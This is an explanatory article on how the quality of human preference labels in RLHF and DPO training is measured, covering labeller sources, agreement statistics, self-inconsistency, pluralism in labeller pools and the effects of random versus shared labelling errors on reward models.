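# Crowdsourced feedback and trained labellers in RLHF: how label quality affects preference tuning

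## How preference tuning uses human judgements, and who supplies them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. For language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, these judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers that people would probably prefer. Anyone who supplies judgements for training is a labeller, whether an hourly contractor, a doctor, or a user who clicked a thumbs-up.

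In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the idea of learning from human preferences to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring a goal from someone's preferences between behaviours. Their motive was that ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula that scores success, and for most things people care about, nobody can write one without leaving loopholes. Researchers first used the modern method on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI then applied it to the language model GPT-3. Their labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

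### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose the language model in training, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, gives two answers to a child's question about why the sky is blue. Answer A explains in three sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but wrongly attributes the colour to reflection from the sea. A labeller reads both and picks A.

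Developers often ask labellers for more than a choice between two answers. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales with five or eight steps running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers may still reduce these ratings to a plain A or B before training. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. When they shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, because comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking therefore give much less information than 36 independent judgements, so the number of comparisons in a preference dataset can overstate how much information it holds.

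From thousands of such choices, developers train a reward model: a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. The link between scores and choices is an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$, answers $A$ and $B$, and a score $r$, it reads

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

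where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In words, the chance that a labeller prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A gap of one point in A's favour means a 73% chance of choosing A, and a gap of two points 88%. Adding ten points to both answers changes nothing.

Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, this means minimising the loss

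$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. If the reward model puts A one point above B and the labeller chose A, that comparison adds about 0.31 to the total. If the labeller chose B, it adds 1.31, and the next update pulls the two scores towards B.

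The formula contains no term for the labeller, so a physicist's choice of A counts the same as a bored stranger's choice of B. The model can only treat their disagreement as chance, which it represents as a narrow gap between the scores. If most labellers believe the story about the sea, the best-fitting score for B is higher than the score for A.

In the last step the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy towards high scores. The quantity it maximises is

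$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how much their probabilities for answers differ. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without this penalty, the policy could produce strange answers unlike any that labellers compared, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

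The reinforcement learning stage needs no new human labels. Ouyang and colleagues first collected human comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, then ran this stage on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring the outputs instead of people. Human choices therefore affect the finished model indirectly, through a reward model that can generalise from labellers' mistakes as well as from their sound judgements.

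Labels also become less informative as the policy changes, because they compare its earlier answers rather than the ones it writes now. A large stock of old comparisons may therefore be less useful than its size suggests. Lambert stresses that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, which is one reason developers collect it in rounds (Meta used 14 for Llama 2).

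### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same objective. If the scores $r$ were known, the policy that maximises the quantity above would have an exact form: take the starting policy's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Turned around, this gives the score in terms of the policy:

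$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it runs over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. Call what remains $h(x,y)$: it is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes an answer than the frozen copy does. Putting $h$ in the place of the score in the reward model's loss gives

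$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Developers can minimise the DPO loss directly on the policy. This raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy, with larger updates for comparisons that the policy currently ranks the other way round. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by today's standards, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

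DPO needs the same comparisons as RLHF and takes in the same errors. Kaufmann and colleagues say one benefit of a separate reward model is that developers can evaluate it in isolation. DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, so developers can't use this check to catch the effects of bad labels before they reach the policy.

### Comparisons are not demonstrations

Labellers also write demonstrations, which are good answers that the model learns to imitate. Training on these usually comes first. Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts before they trained on any comparisons.

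Comparing two answers is easier than writing one, and someone who could not explain light scattering may still recognise the better of two explanations. Training a model to imitate written examples also ties it to the skill of the people who wrote them, whereas a labeller can reward an answer better than any they could write. These two advantages are much of the case for preference tuning, and they are why developers can consider using large pools of non-experts as labellers.

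Much of the argument for small, careful datasets comes from demonstrations, and it's not obvious that it carries over to comparisons. The model learns to reproduce every word of a demonstration, so a few hundred well-written answers contain a lot of training material, and a sloppy one directly trains it to write sloppily. A binary comparison carries at most one bit of information, and it is only relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. One wrong comparison does limited damage if enough others are right, but a few hundred right ones can't convey very much either. Evidence that a thousand demonstrations are enough is therefore at most a hint about how many comparisons are needed.

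### Who the labellers are

Five groups supply nearly all human preference labels. Practice varies, but the typical arrangements look like this:

| Source | Recruitment | Pay | Instruction | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Open online marketplace | Small sums per task | A short written guide | Test questions; overlap with other workers |
| Trained labellers | Contract or data vendor, after screening | Hourly or by contract | Long guidelines, practice, answers to questions | Continuing review, with corrections |
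| Domain experts | By degree, licence or work experience | The highest rates | Guidelines on top of professional training | Difficult, since the checker needs the same knowledge |
| Volunteers | Interest in a project | None | Whatever they are willing to read | Other volunteers; later filtering |
| Users | They already use the product | None | Almost none | Later filtering, if any |

Most crowdworkers are paid, though not well, even though people often contrast "crowdsourced" with "paid". Labellers' pay and training vary independently. OpenAI recruited some of the roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, its tuned version of GPT-3, through Upwork, an open freelance marketplace. They became trained labellers through a screening test and the instruction that followed. Job titles are also an unreliable sign of training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage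 reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues company policies, describes hiring workers through "data work platforms" for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The company calls them crowd workers, a term that doesn't indicate how much training they get.

Labelling platforms have been shifting from generalist work to tasks that need field expertise or a postgraduate degree, according to Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code*. The article describes contractors with software engineering backgrounds who followed guidelines from the data company Snorkel to choose between code from two models, without knowing which versions they were judging.

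Users may label outputs without thinking of it as labelling. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the user selects. Lambert notes that some companies use such choices only to evaluate their models, not to train them. It can also be hard to distinguish users from volunteers. Visitors to Arena, a public site that shows answers from two models side by side, may come to contribute a vote, to try the models, or both.

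Buying preference data from a vendor costs far more than collecting thumbs-up ratings, which cost the developer almost nothing. Lambert gives an example of a smaller vendor contract that costs about $500,000 over six weeks, with a larger share of the early batches discarded.

### Human preferences in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of feedback. One substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses, often using principles that people wrote. Another is an automatically checkable reward, based on whether a program passes its unit tests, for example, or whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution. *RubricHub* (2026), which presents a dataset of machine-written grading criteria, notes in its survey of earlier work that checkable rewards require a clear ground truth, which open-ended tasks lack.

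Rubrics are meant to fill that gap. A rubric for the question about the sky might list "mentions scattering", "makes no false claim" and "a ten-year-old could follow it". Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the answer's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. The scorer is often another language model. Rubrics are attractive because a developer can see why an answer scored badly, which a single number from a reward model doesn't show.

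Still, Shan and Shao, writing in August 2026, call RLHF the dominant way of aligning language models with human preferences. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preferences with rubrics, treats them as the two main forms of supervision wherever answers can't be checked automatically. It also describes how researchers use rubrics to generate artificial preference data, and preference data to train models that write rubrics. Some of the human judgement has therefore moved from picking answers to writing principles and criteria, such as expert-written rubrics. A model trained on few human comparisons may still depend on such comparisons indirectly.

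Outsiders can't say how many human comparisons go into a current leading model. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" and adds that chats may enter training when users press the thumbs or feedback buttons. It doesn't separate human preferences from machine ones or identify the labellers.

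Anthropic is not unusual in this. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. They had rewritten most of the questions and made several stricter, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The average for disclosing how they acquire data was 31%; OpenAI scored 8% and Anthropic 25%. Three questions in that group cover where human data comes from, what instructions the workers get, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the detailed scoring for Claude 4, gives Anthropic zero on all three. On the third, the graders found substantial information on worker protections, but information on pay was missing.

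Most of the available evidence on label quality comes from academic experiments, a few public datasets, and company papers from when companies still described their labelling in detail. Much of that work used models that are small or old by current standards.

A popular product can collect the cheapest labels in the greatest numbers, which raises two questions. Can a million careless clicks improve a model as much as a few thousand careful judgements? And if free feedback does improve a commercial model, is it fair to take it from people who get nothing in return and may not know they gave it?

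## How the quality of a preference label is measured

Careful preference labels are hard to tell from careless ones because most comparisons have no answer key. Researchers therefore measure how often labellers agree with each other, or with a gold label, which is a judgement that somebody has decided to treat as correct. Both methods produce a percentage that is easy to misread.

### Agreement, kappa and gold labels

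The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two labellers choose the same answer. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce given how often each labeller picks each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two labellers judge the same 100 comparisons:

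| | Second labeller picks A | Second labeller picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First labeller picks B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 75 comparisons. By chance, they would both pick A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of cases and both pick B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, so $p_e$ is 0.51 and kappa is 0.24 / 0.49, or about 0.49. When both labellers pick A and B about equally often, kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate, minus one.

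Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. If two people screen 100 answers for harm and each flags ten, but they flag only two of the same answers, they agree on 84 answers. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11.

Agreement rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers count ties the same way. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares machine-generated research ideas, pairs of human judges gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite winners 10% of the time. In the rest, one judge declared a tie and the other didn't.

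Researchers measure agreement on scales that run from "much better" to "slightly better" with a weighted kappa, which usually penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports this figure for an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people judged most comparisons. The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar labels for each comparison, and dropping the comparisons where even those three lay far apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping comparisons whose average label was near zero raised it to 0.878. This filtering selects for agreement, so it would raise kappa even if the labellers had clicked at random. The filtered labels may well be better training data, but the 0.878 is a poor guide to how reliably the labellers worked.

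Labellers can also be scored against gold labels, but people assign those too and can get them wrong. If a labeller is right with probability $q$, the gold label is right with probability $g$, and their errors are independent, the two match with probability $qg + (1-q)(1-g)$. A flawless labeller checked against gold labels that are 90% right therefore scores 90%, and one who is right 84% of the time scores 77%. If the gold set contains only clear-cut cases, a high score is also weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones.

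### What agreement implies about accuracy

Without gold labels, one can still estimate accuracy from agreement, given some strong assumptions. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two labellers each find it with probability $q$, independently of one another. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since with only two options two wrong labels are the same label. The agreement rate $a$ is then

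$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

OpenAI reported 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers. Putting 0.726 into the formula gives an accuracy of about 84%, or a noise rate of 16%. Labels can therefore be fairly accurate even when agreement is mediocre. By the same formula, 60% agreement implies 72% accuracy and 90% agreement implies 95%.

The equation has another solution, 16%. Two people who reliably pick the worse answer agree just as often as two who reliably pick the better one, so the agreement rate can't be used to distinguish the two pairs.

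Shared errors do the most damage to the estimate. Imagine that in a fifth of the comparisons the wrong answer is so fluent that everybody falls for it, and that on the rest each labeller is right 90% of the time. They agree on all of the traps and on 82% of the others, which makes 85.6% overall. The formula converts this to 92% accuracy, while their true accuracy is 72%. In general, if $c$ is the covariance between the two labellers being right, the agreement rate is

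$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2 + 2c$$

and the simple conversion treats $c$ as zero. A positive $c$ doesn't even require a shared misconception. If half the comparisons are obvious and the other half are coin tosses, labellers agree 75% of the time, for an implied accuracy of 85% and a true one of 75%. Since some comparisons are always harder than others, the 84% for InstructGPT is best read as something like an upper limit.

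Estimating labellers' accuracy from how often they agree assumes that a right answer exists. If half of all people like short answers, half like long ones, and everyone reports their own taste perfectly, two random labellers will agree half the time. The formula then puts their accuracy at 50%, the same as if they had tossed coins. This estimate is useful only to someone who already knows why the labellers disagree.

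### Why labellers disagree

In the earlier example, one answer about the blue sky is short and correct, and the other is longer, friendlier and wrong about the sea. A careless labeller may pick the wrong one after reading only its first line. Someone who reads both closely may still pick it because they don't know that the explanation is false. Two people who know the physics may choose differently because they disagree about whether a child needs warmth or the right answer. A labeller with no view on which answer is better may click one because the task requires a choice.

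When one labeller chooses A and another chooses B, the dataset doesn't show why they disagreed. One of them may have been careless, which attention checks can catch, or may have lacked knowledge that training or expertise can supply. They may also differ in taste or values, which isn't a defect, so correcting the difference would destroy information. If nobody has a settled opinion, it may be best to stop asking the question.

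Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in the disputed comparisons. They used MultiPref, which has roughly 10,000 comparisons with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2, which has roughly 12,000 with three to five labellers each. They called a comparison diverging if labellers chose opposite answers and at least one of them felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons were diverging. Weighted kappa, with the disputed comparisons included, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

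The researchers then sorted samples of these disputes by cause. A dispute could have several causes, and the commonest were these:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
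| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes by labellers. That is plausible, but the method can't quite establish it. They categorised the disagreements by their own interpretation, and their agreement with each other about the causes was moderate (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Two answers also nearly always differ in length, so a random click could easily be mistaken for a preference for brevity. The table shows that labellers often had a reasonable basis for disagreeing, but it doesn't show that this was why they disagreed.

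If disagreement between labellers came mainly from the comparisons themselves, people should disagree on the same comparisons however they are asked about them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by having the same people label the same data in two ways. After an hour of training, 33 computer science students labelled 720 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, with two students labelling each one. They rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers.

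Overall agreement was similar in both formats. Students made the same choice 59% of the time when comparing, and their separate ratings implied the same choice 54% of the time. Individual labels differed much more between formats. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by that student's own ratings only 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie counts as matching any choice. The sets of comparisons with sharp disagreement in each format had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets.

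Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that ambiguity depends more on the task design than on the items. This inference needs some caution because each item has only two labels, so a single mistake can make a clear comparison look contentious, and mistakes fall on different items each time. Labellers disagreed sharply on about 10% of items in one format and 13% in the other, so chance would have given an overlap of about 0.11. The observed overlap was 0.25, about twice that, which suggests that some comparisons really are contentious but that most disagreements don't recur when the format changes.

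### When people disagree with themselves

When a person answers the same question differently the second time, differences in taste and knowledge between people can't be the reason, so the change mostly reflects carelessness or indecision. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total and chose the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better. The lower rate is hard to distinguish from chance.

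The sample is tiny, but the people were judging answers to their own questions, so ignorance of what the user wanted can't explain their inconsistency. If each judgement varies independently, two people with identical tastes and this much inconsistency would also agree only 68% of the time. A fair amount of the disagreement between labellers may therefore come from each person's inconsistency rather than from differences between them.

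The survey researcher Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart, as if they had no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference datasets contain many such "non-attitudes", along with preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One of their sources is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), which contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people. One participant saw the same exchange three times, "Hello" answered with an offer of help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

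The wording of a request can affect its rating as much as time does. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

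Removing the labellers with high inconsistency flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, the researchers measured inconsistency by theme rather than with repeated questions. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random selections of that person's ratings. A thoughtful labeller who finds some privacy requests innocent and others dangerous would therefore get a high inconsistency score.

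Any change to the pool of labellers also flips some verdicts. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of labellers flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. But the consistent half also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and chance can't explain the direction of that difference. Filtering labellers by consistency would therefore make a dataset stricter about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether it would produce a better reward model.

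Giving a labeller the same item twice is a more direct check, and it is cheap. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. But repeats won't show that one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, because each may apply their own reading consistently.

Asking labellers for written reasons is a weaker safeguard than it appears. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 crowdworkers to choose between two answers and then explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

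Labellers who miss a swap may have forgotten a text they just read or trusted the page in front of them, so missing it doesn't prove that their original choice was arbitrary. But fluent reasons are poor evidence that a labeller chose carefully. The same crowdworkers matched the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Whose judgement a label should express

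So far, a good label has meant one that is right, or at least stable. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely specify whose standard determines what is right, and distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the people it affects.

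| Role | A good label | Appropriate check |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Matches what the designers would have chosen | The designers' gold labels; agreement between labellers |
| Evidence about facts | Is true | Relevant expertise; agreement between labellers |
| Evidence about preferences | Reports a view that people in the population hold | A representative sample |
| Authority | Is the labeller's own decision | Random or representative selection |

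One labeller in ten might call a joke offensive. Under extension, that label is a mistake if the designers agree with the other nine, and a developer may reasonably retrain or drop a labeller who makes many mistakes. If the joke's offensiveness depends on community standards, the label is data, and the correct finding is that 10% object. Under authority, the label is a vote, and the designers have no right to delete it even if it loses.

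The usual quality checks suit some purposes and undermine others. OpenAI said its InstructGPT labellers were standing in for its own researchers, so it made sense to screen them by agreement with those researchers. The same screening would ruin an opinion poll, and so would the filtering that raised kappa to 0.88 in the NVIDIA data. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work as an example of the evidence role, because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them by agreement.

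Coyne recommends splitting up a dataset that serves several purposes. Labels on tone can follow the designers' taste, but labels on medication doses need to be evidence about facts, labels on offensiveness need to be evidence about community views, and labels on how to handle political controversy need authority. This seems right, though the labellers' authority is the hardest part to believe in. No single labeller has a mandate from the public, and a company chooses the questions and can discard the answers. Coyne replies that a representative group can have authority that its members lack, provided the company agrees to be bound by the group's answers. Without that commitment, describing labels as the public's choice mostly helps a company deny responsibility for its model.

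If the target is a spread of opinion, a majority label is the wrong thing to record because it discards minority views as noise. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose using the share of labellers who prefer each answer as the target. They train a small set of reward models instead of one, weighted so that if 60% of people prefer answer A, models with 60% of the total weight do too. A label from the other 40% then counts as accurate information about the population.

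### Is a broad pool a form of quality?

For a factual question, a broader range of labellers adds little by itself. A perfectly representative panel would only measure how many people hold a false belief, such as that the sea colours the sky. Diverse labellers may still notice harms that outsiders overlook, as Coyne points out. The case for a broad panel is stronger when the label is meant to express what people want, and two large datasets make it possible to test that case.

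Kirk and colleagues recruited people born in 75 countries for PRISM and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023, often about values or controversial subjects. The models' ranking depended on who judged them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Samples of only 100 people gave very noisy rankings, so not every such shift reflects a cultural difference.

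Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation to see whether this matters to users. They repeatedly drew a small group from their American or British sample, used its average ratings to select a model, and calculated how well that model suited everyone. Larger groups generally chose better than smaller ones. For the American population, groups of 100 men chose worse than groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Compared with those same mixed groups, groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the population better on average but left non-white participants worse off. A developer looking only at average satisfaction would have concluded that the all-white pool was of higher quality.

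No choice of pool could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model in the American sample had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite out of four. The experiment also tested only the choice between finished models, all now old, and not the training of a new one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites similar evidence on training from the same year, in which labellers' demographics, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement could each change how a tuned model behaved. PRISM's breadth is also limited, since its participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers and skewed white, Western and educated.

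A broad pool of labellers is also of little use if the responses they compare are too similar to reveal their disagreements. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some labellers would want a religious answer and others a secular one, but if the model offers four secular answers, the labels can't show that anyone wanted a religious one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that this is normal. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the output of 21 language models. People varied widely in the values they favoured, while the models' English answers clustered in a region covering only 41% of human preferences.

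The researchers tried to train models towards traditional, secular and other values, using PRISM's prompts. Training on PRISM's original answers barely changed the models. The researchers then asked a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values". Models trained on these answers expressed the intended values better than their original versions about 70 to 90% of the time. A language model did all the labelling, so the experiment isolates the effect of the answers from that of label quality, but it doesn't show how well human labels would have worked.

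Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the same method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Unlike many crowdworkers, these people were trained and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, so the labelling was careful as well as broad. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. In both PRISM and Anthropic's older dataset, each prompt had a single labeller, so no one can tell from the labels alone whether a choice was a mistake, a minority preference or what nearly everyone would have chosen.

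## What wrong labels do to the reward model and to the trained model

The harm from wrong labels depends largely on whether the errors are random or consistently favour the same kind of response. Random errors mostly make what the model learns less precise, so a dataset with many of them can still train a good model. Even a few consistent errors can train a bad one, because the model learns a false preference from them.

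### Random mistakes narrow the gap between scores

Suppose that a share $p$ of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and that slips of attention reverse each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers contain. The dataset shows a vote for A if someone preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did. The observed share is therefore

$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

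Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde{p} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Noise shrinks the gap between every preference probability and 50% by the same factor. If it reverses fewer than half of the labels, the better answer still wins more often. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that the same formula describes the best policy DPO can find with unlimited noisy data.

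In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. If 90% of labellers prefer A, the gap is about 2.20. With a noise rate of 30%, the observed share is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, which gives a gap of only 0.66 (that the two numbers match is a coincidence). The effect is strongest on the clearest cases:

| True share preferring A | True gap | Observed share at 30% noise | Learned gap |
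|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 70% | 0.83 |

At this noise rate no gap can exceed 0.85, because even a unanimous preference appears in the labels as a 70% preference. A reward model trained on such labels can barely distinguish an answer that wins 90% of the time from one that wins 99% of the time.

The gap shrinks because both DPO and reward model training make larger updates the more strongly the current scores contradict a label. At a gap of 2.20, a vote for A has a weight of 0.1 and a vote for B has 0.9. With clean labels, A gets nine votes for every vote for B, so the two sides balance. If noise raises B's share to 34%, the votes for B have a combined weight of 0.31 against 0.07 for A, and the gap shrinks until it reaches 0.66. Liang and colleagues regard this weighting as risky because a wrong label changes the policy most when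 the policy already ranks the answers correctly. But the same weighting also lets a model unlearn its own mistakes.

Smaller gaps needn't ruin the policy. The ideal policy scales starting probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.66 still multiplies the odds of A against B by about 760. Clean labels would have multiplied them by billions, but in either case the policy almost always picks A over B. A developer can also lower $\beta$ to offset some of the shrinkage, but not all, because noise compresses large gaps more than small ones.

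This argument assumes enough data for the random errors to average out. These errors weaken the signal without reducing the chance variation in a finite dataset, so a developer needs more comparisons to learn the same thing.

### Shared mistakes reverse the order

Now suppose that 70% of labellers wrongly prefer the answer that attributes the sky's colour to the sea. The reward model learns a gap of 0.85 in favour of that answer, and more labels from the same pool only make the estimate of the gap more precise. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 4,800, so the trained model is almost certain to give it.

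This problem is hard to detect from the overall noise rate. If such traps make up a tenth of the comparisons and every other label is right, only 7% of the labels are wrong. A dataset with 30% random flips has a much higher noise rate, yet a model trained on it would get the sky example right.

A reward model can also generalise a mistake that labellers share. If labellers prefer wrong answers to hard questions because they sound confident, the reward model may learn to score confidence itself highly. Reinforcement learning will then push the policy towards answers more confident than any the labellers saw.

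Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compare the two kinds of damage in a simulation where the true preference is a known set of weights on an answer's features. The angle between the true and learned weights measures error in the features' relative weights, regardless of their overall size. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the angle for DPO was about 22 degrees when labels were flipped at random and about 34 degrees when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Training on the correct labels gave an angle of 9 degrees in both cases. Adjusting for the overall flip rate reduced the total error by restoring the size of the weights, but it hardly changed either angle.

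### How much random noise training can take

Two experiments from 2024 seem to give conflicting results on how harmful random noise is. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured its effect on the finished policy. The Google researchers replaced human labellers with an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth, so that they knew which labels were wrong. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of Reddit summaries and chatbot replies. The researchers corrupted a chosen share of the reward model's labels for those pairs, then tuned the language model on the noisy data with DPO.

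Each tuned model was measured by its win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored its answer higher than the untuned model's. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Tuning still helped at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels contain no information, it made the model slightly worse.

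The formula for random flips accounts for much of this pattern, because each additional ten percentage points of noise removes a larger share of the remaining signal. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ falls by a quarter when noise rises from 10% to 20%, falls by half from 30% to 40%, and reaches zero at 50%.

Gao and colleagues also tried noise that fell mostly on close comparisons, and noise added to the reward model's scores. At the same noise rate, all three kinds did similar harm. Every kind they tested scatters around the truth and favours no particular trait, so we can't conclude that mistakes labellers share would do no more harm than these.

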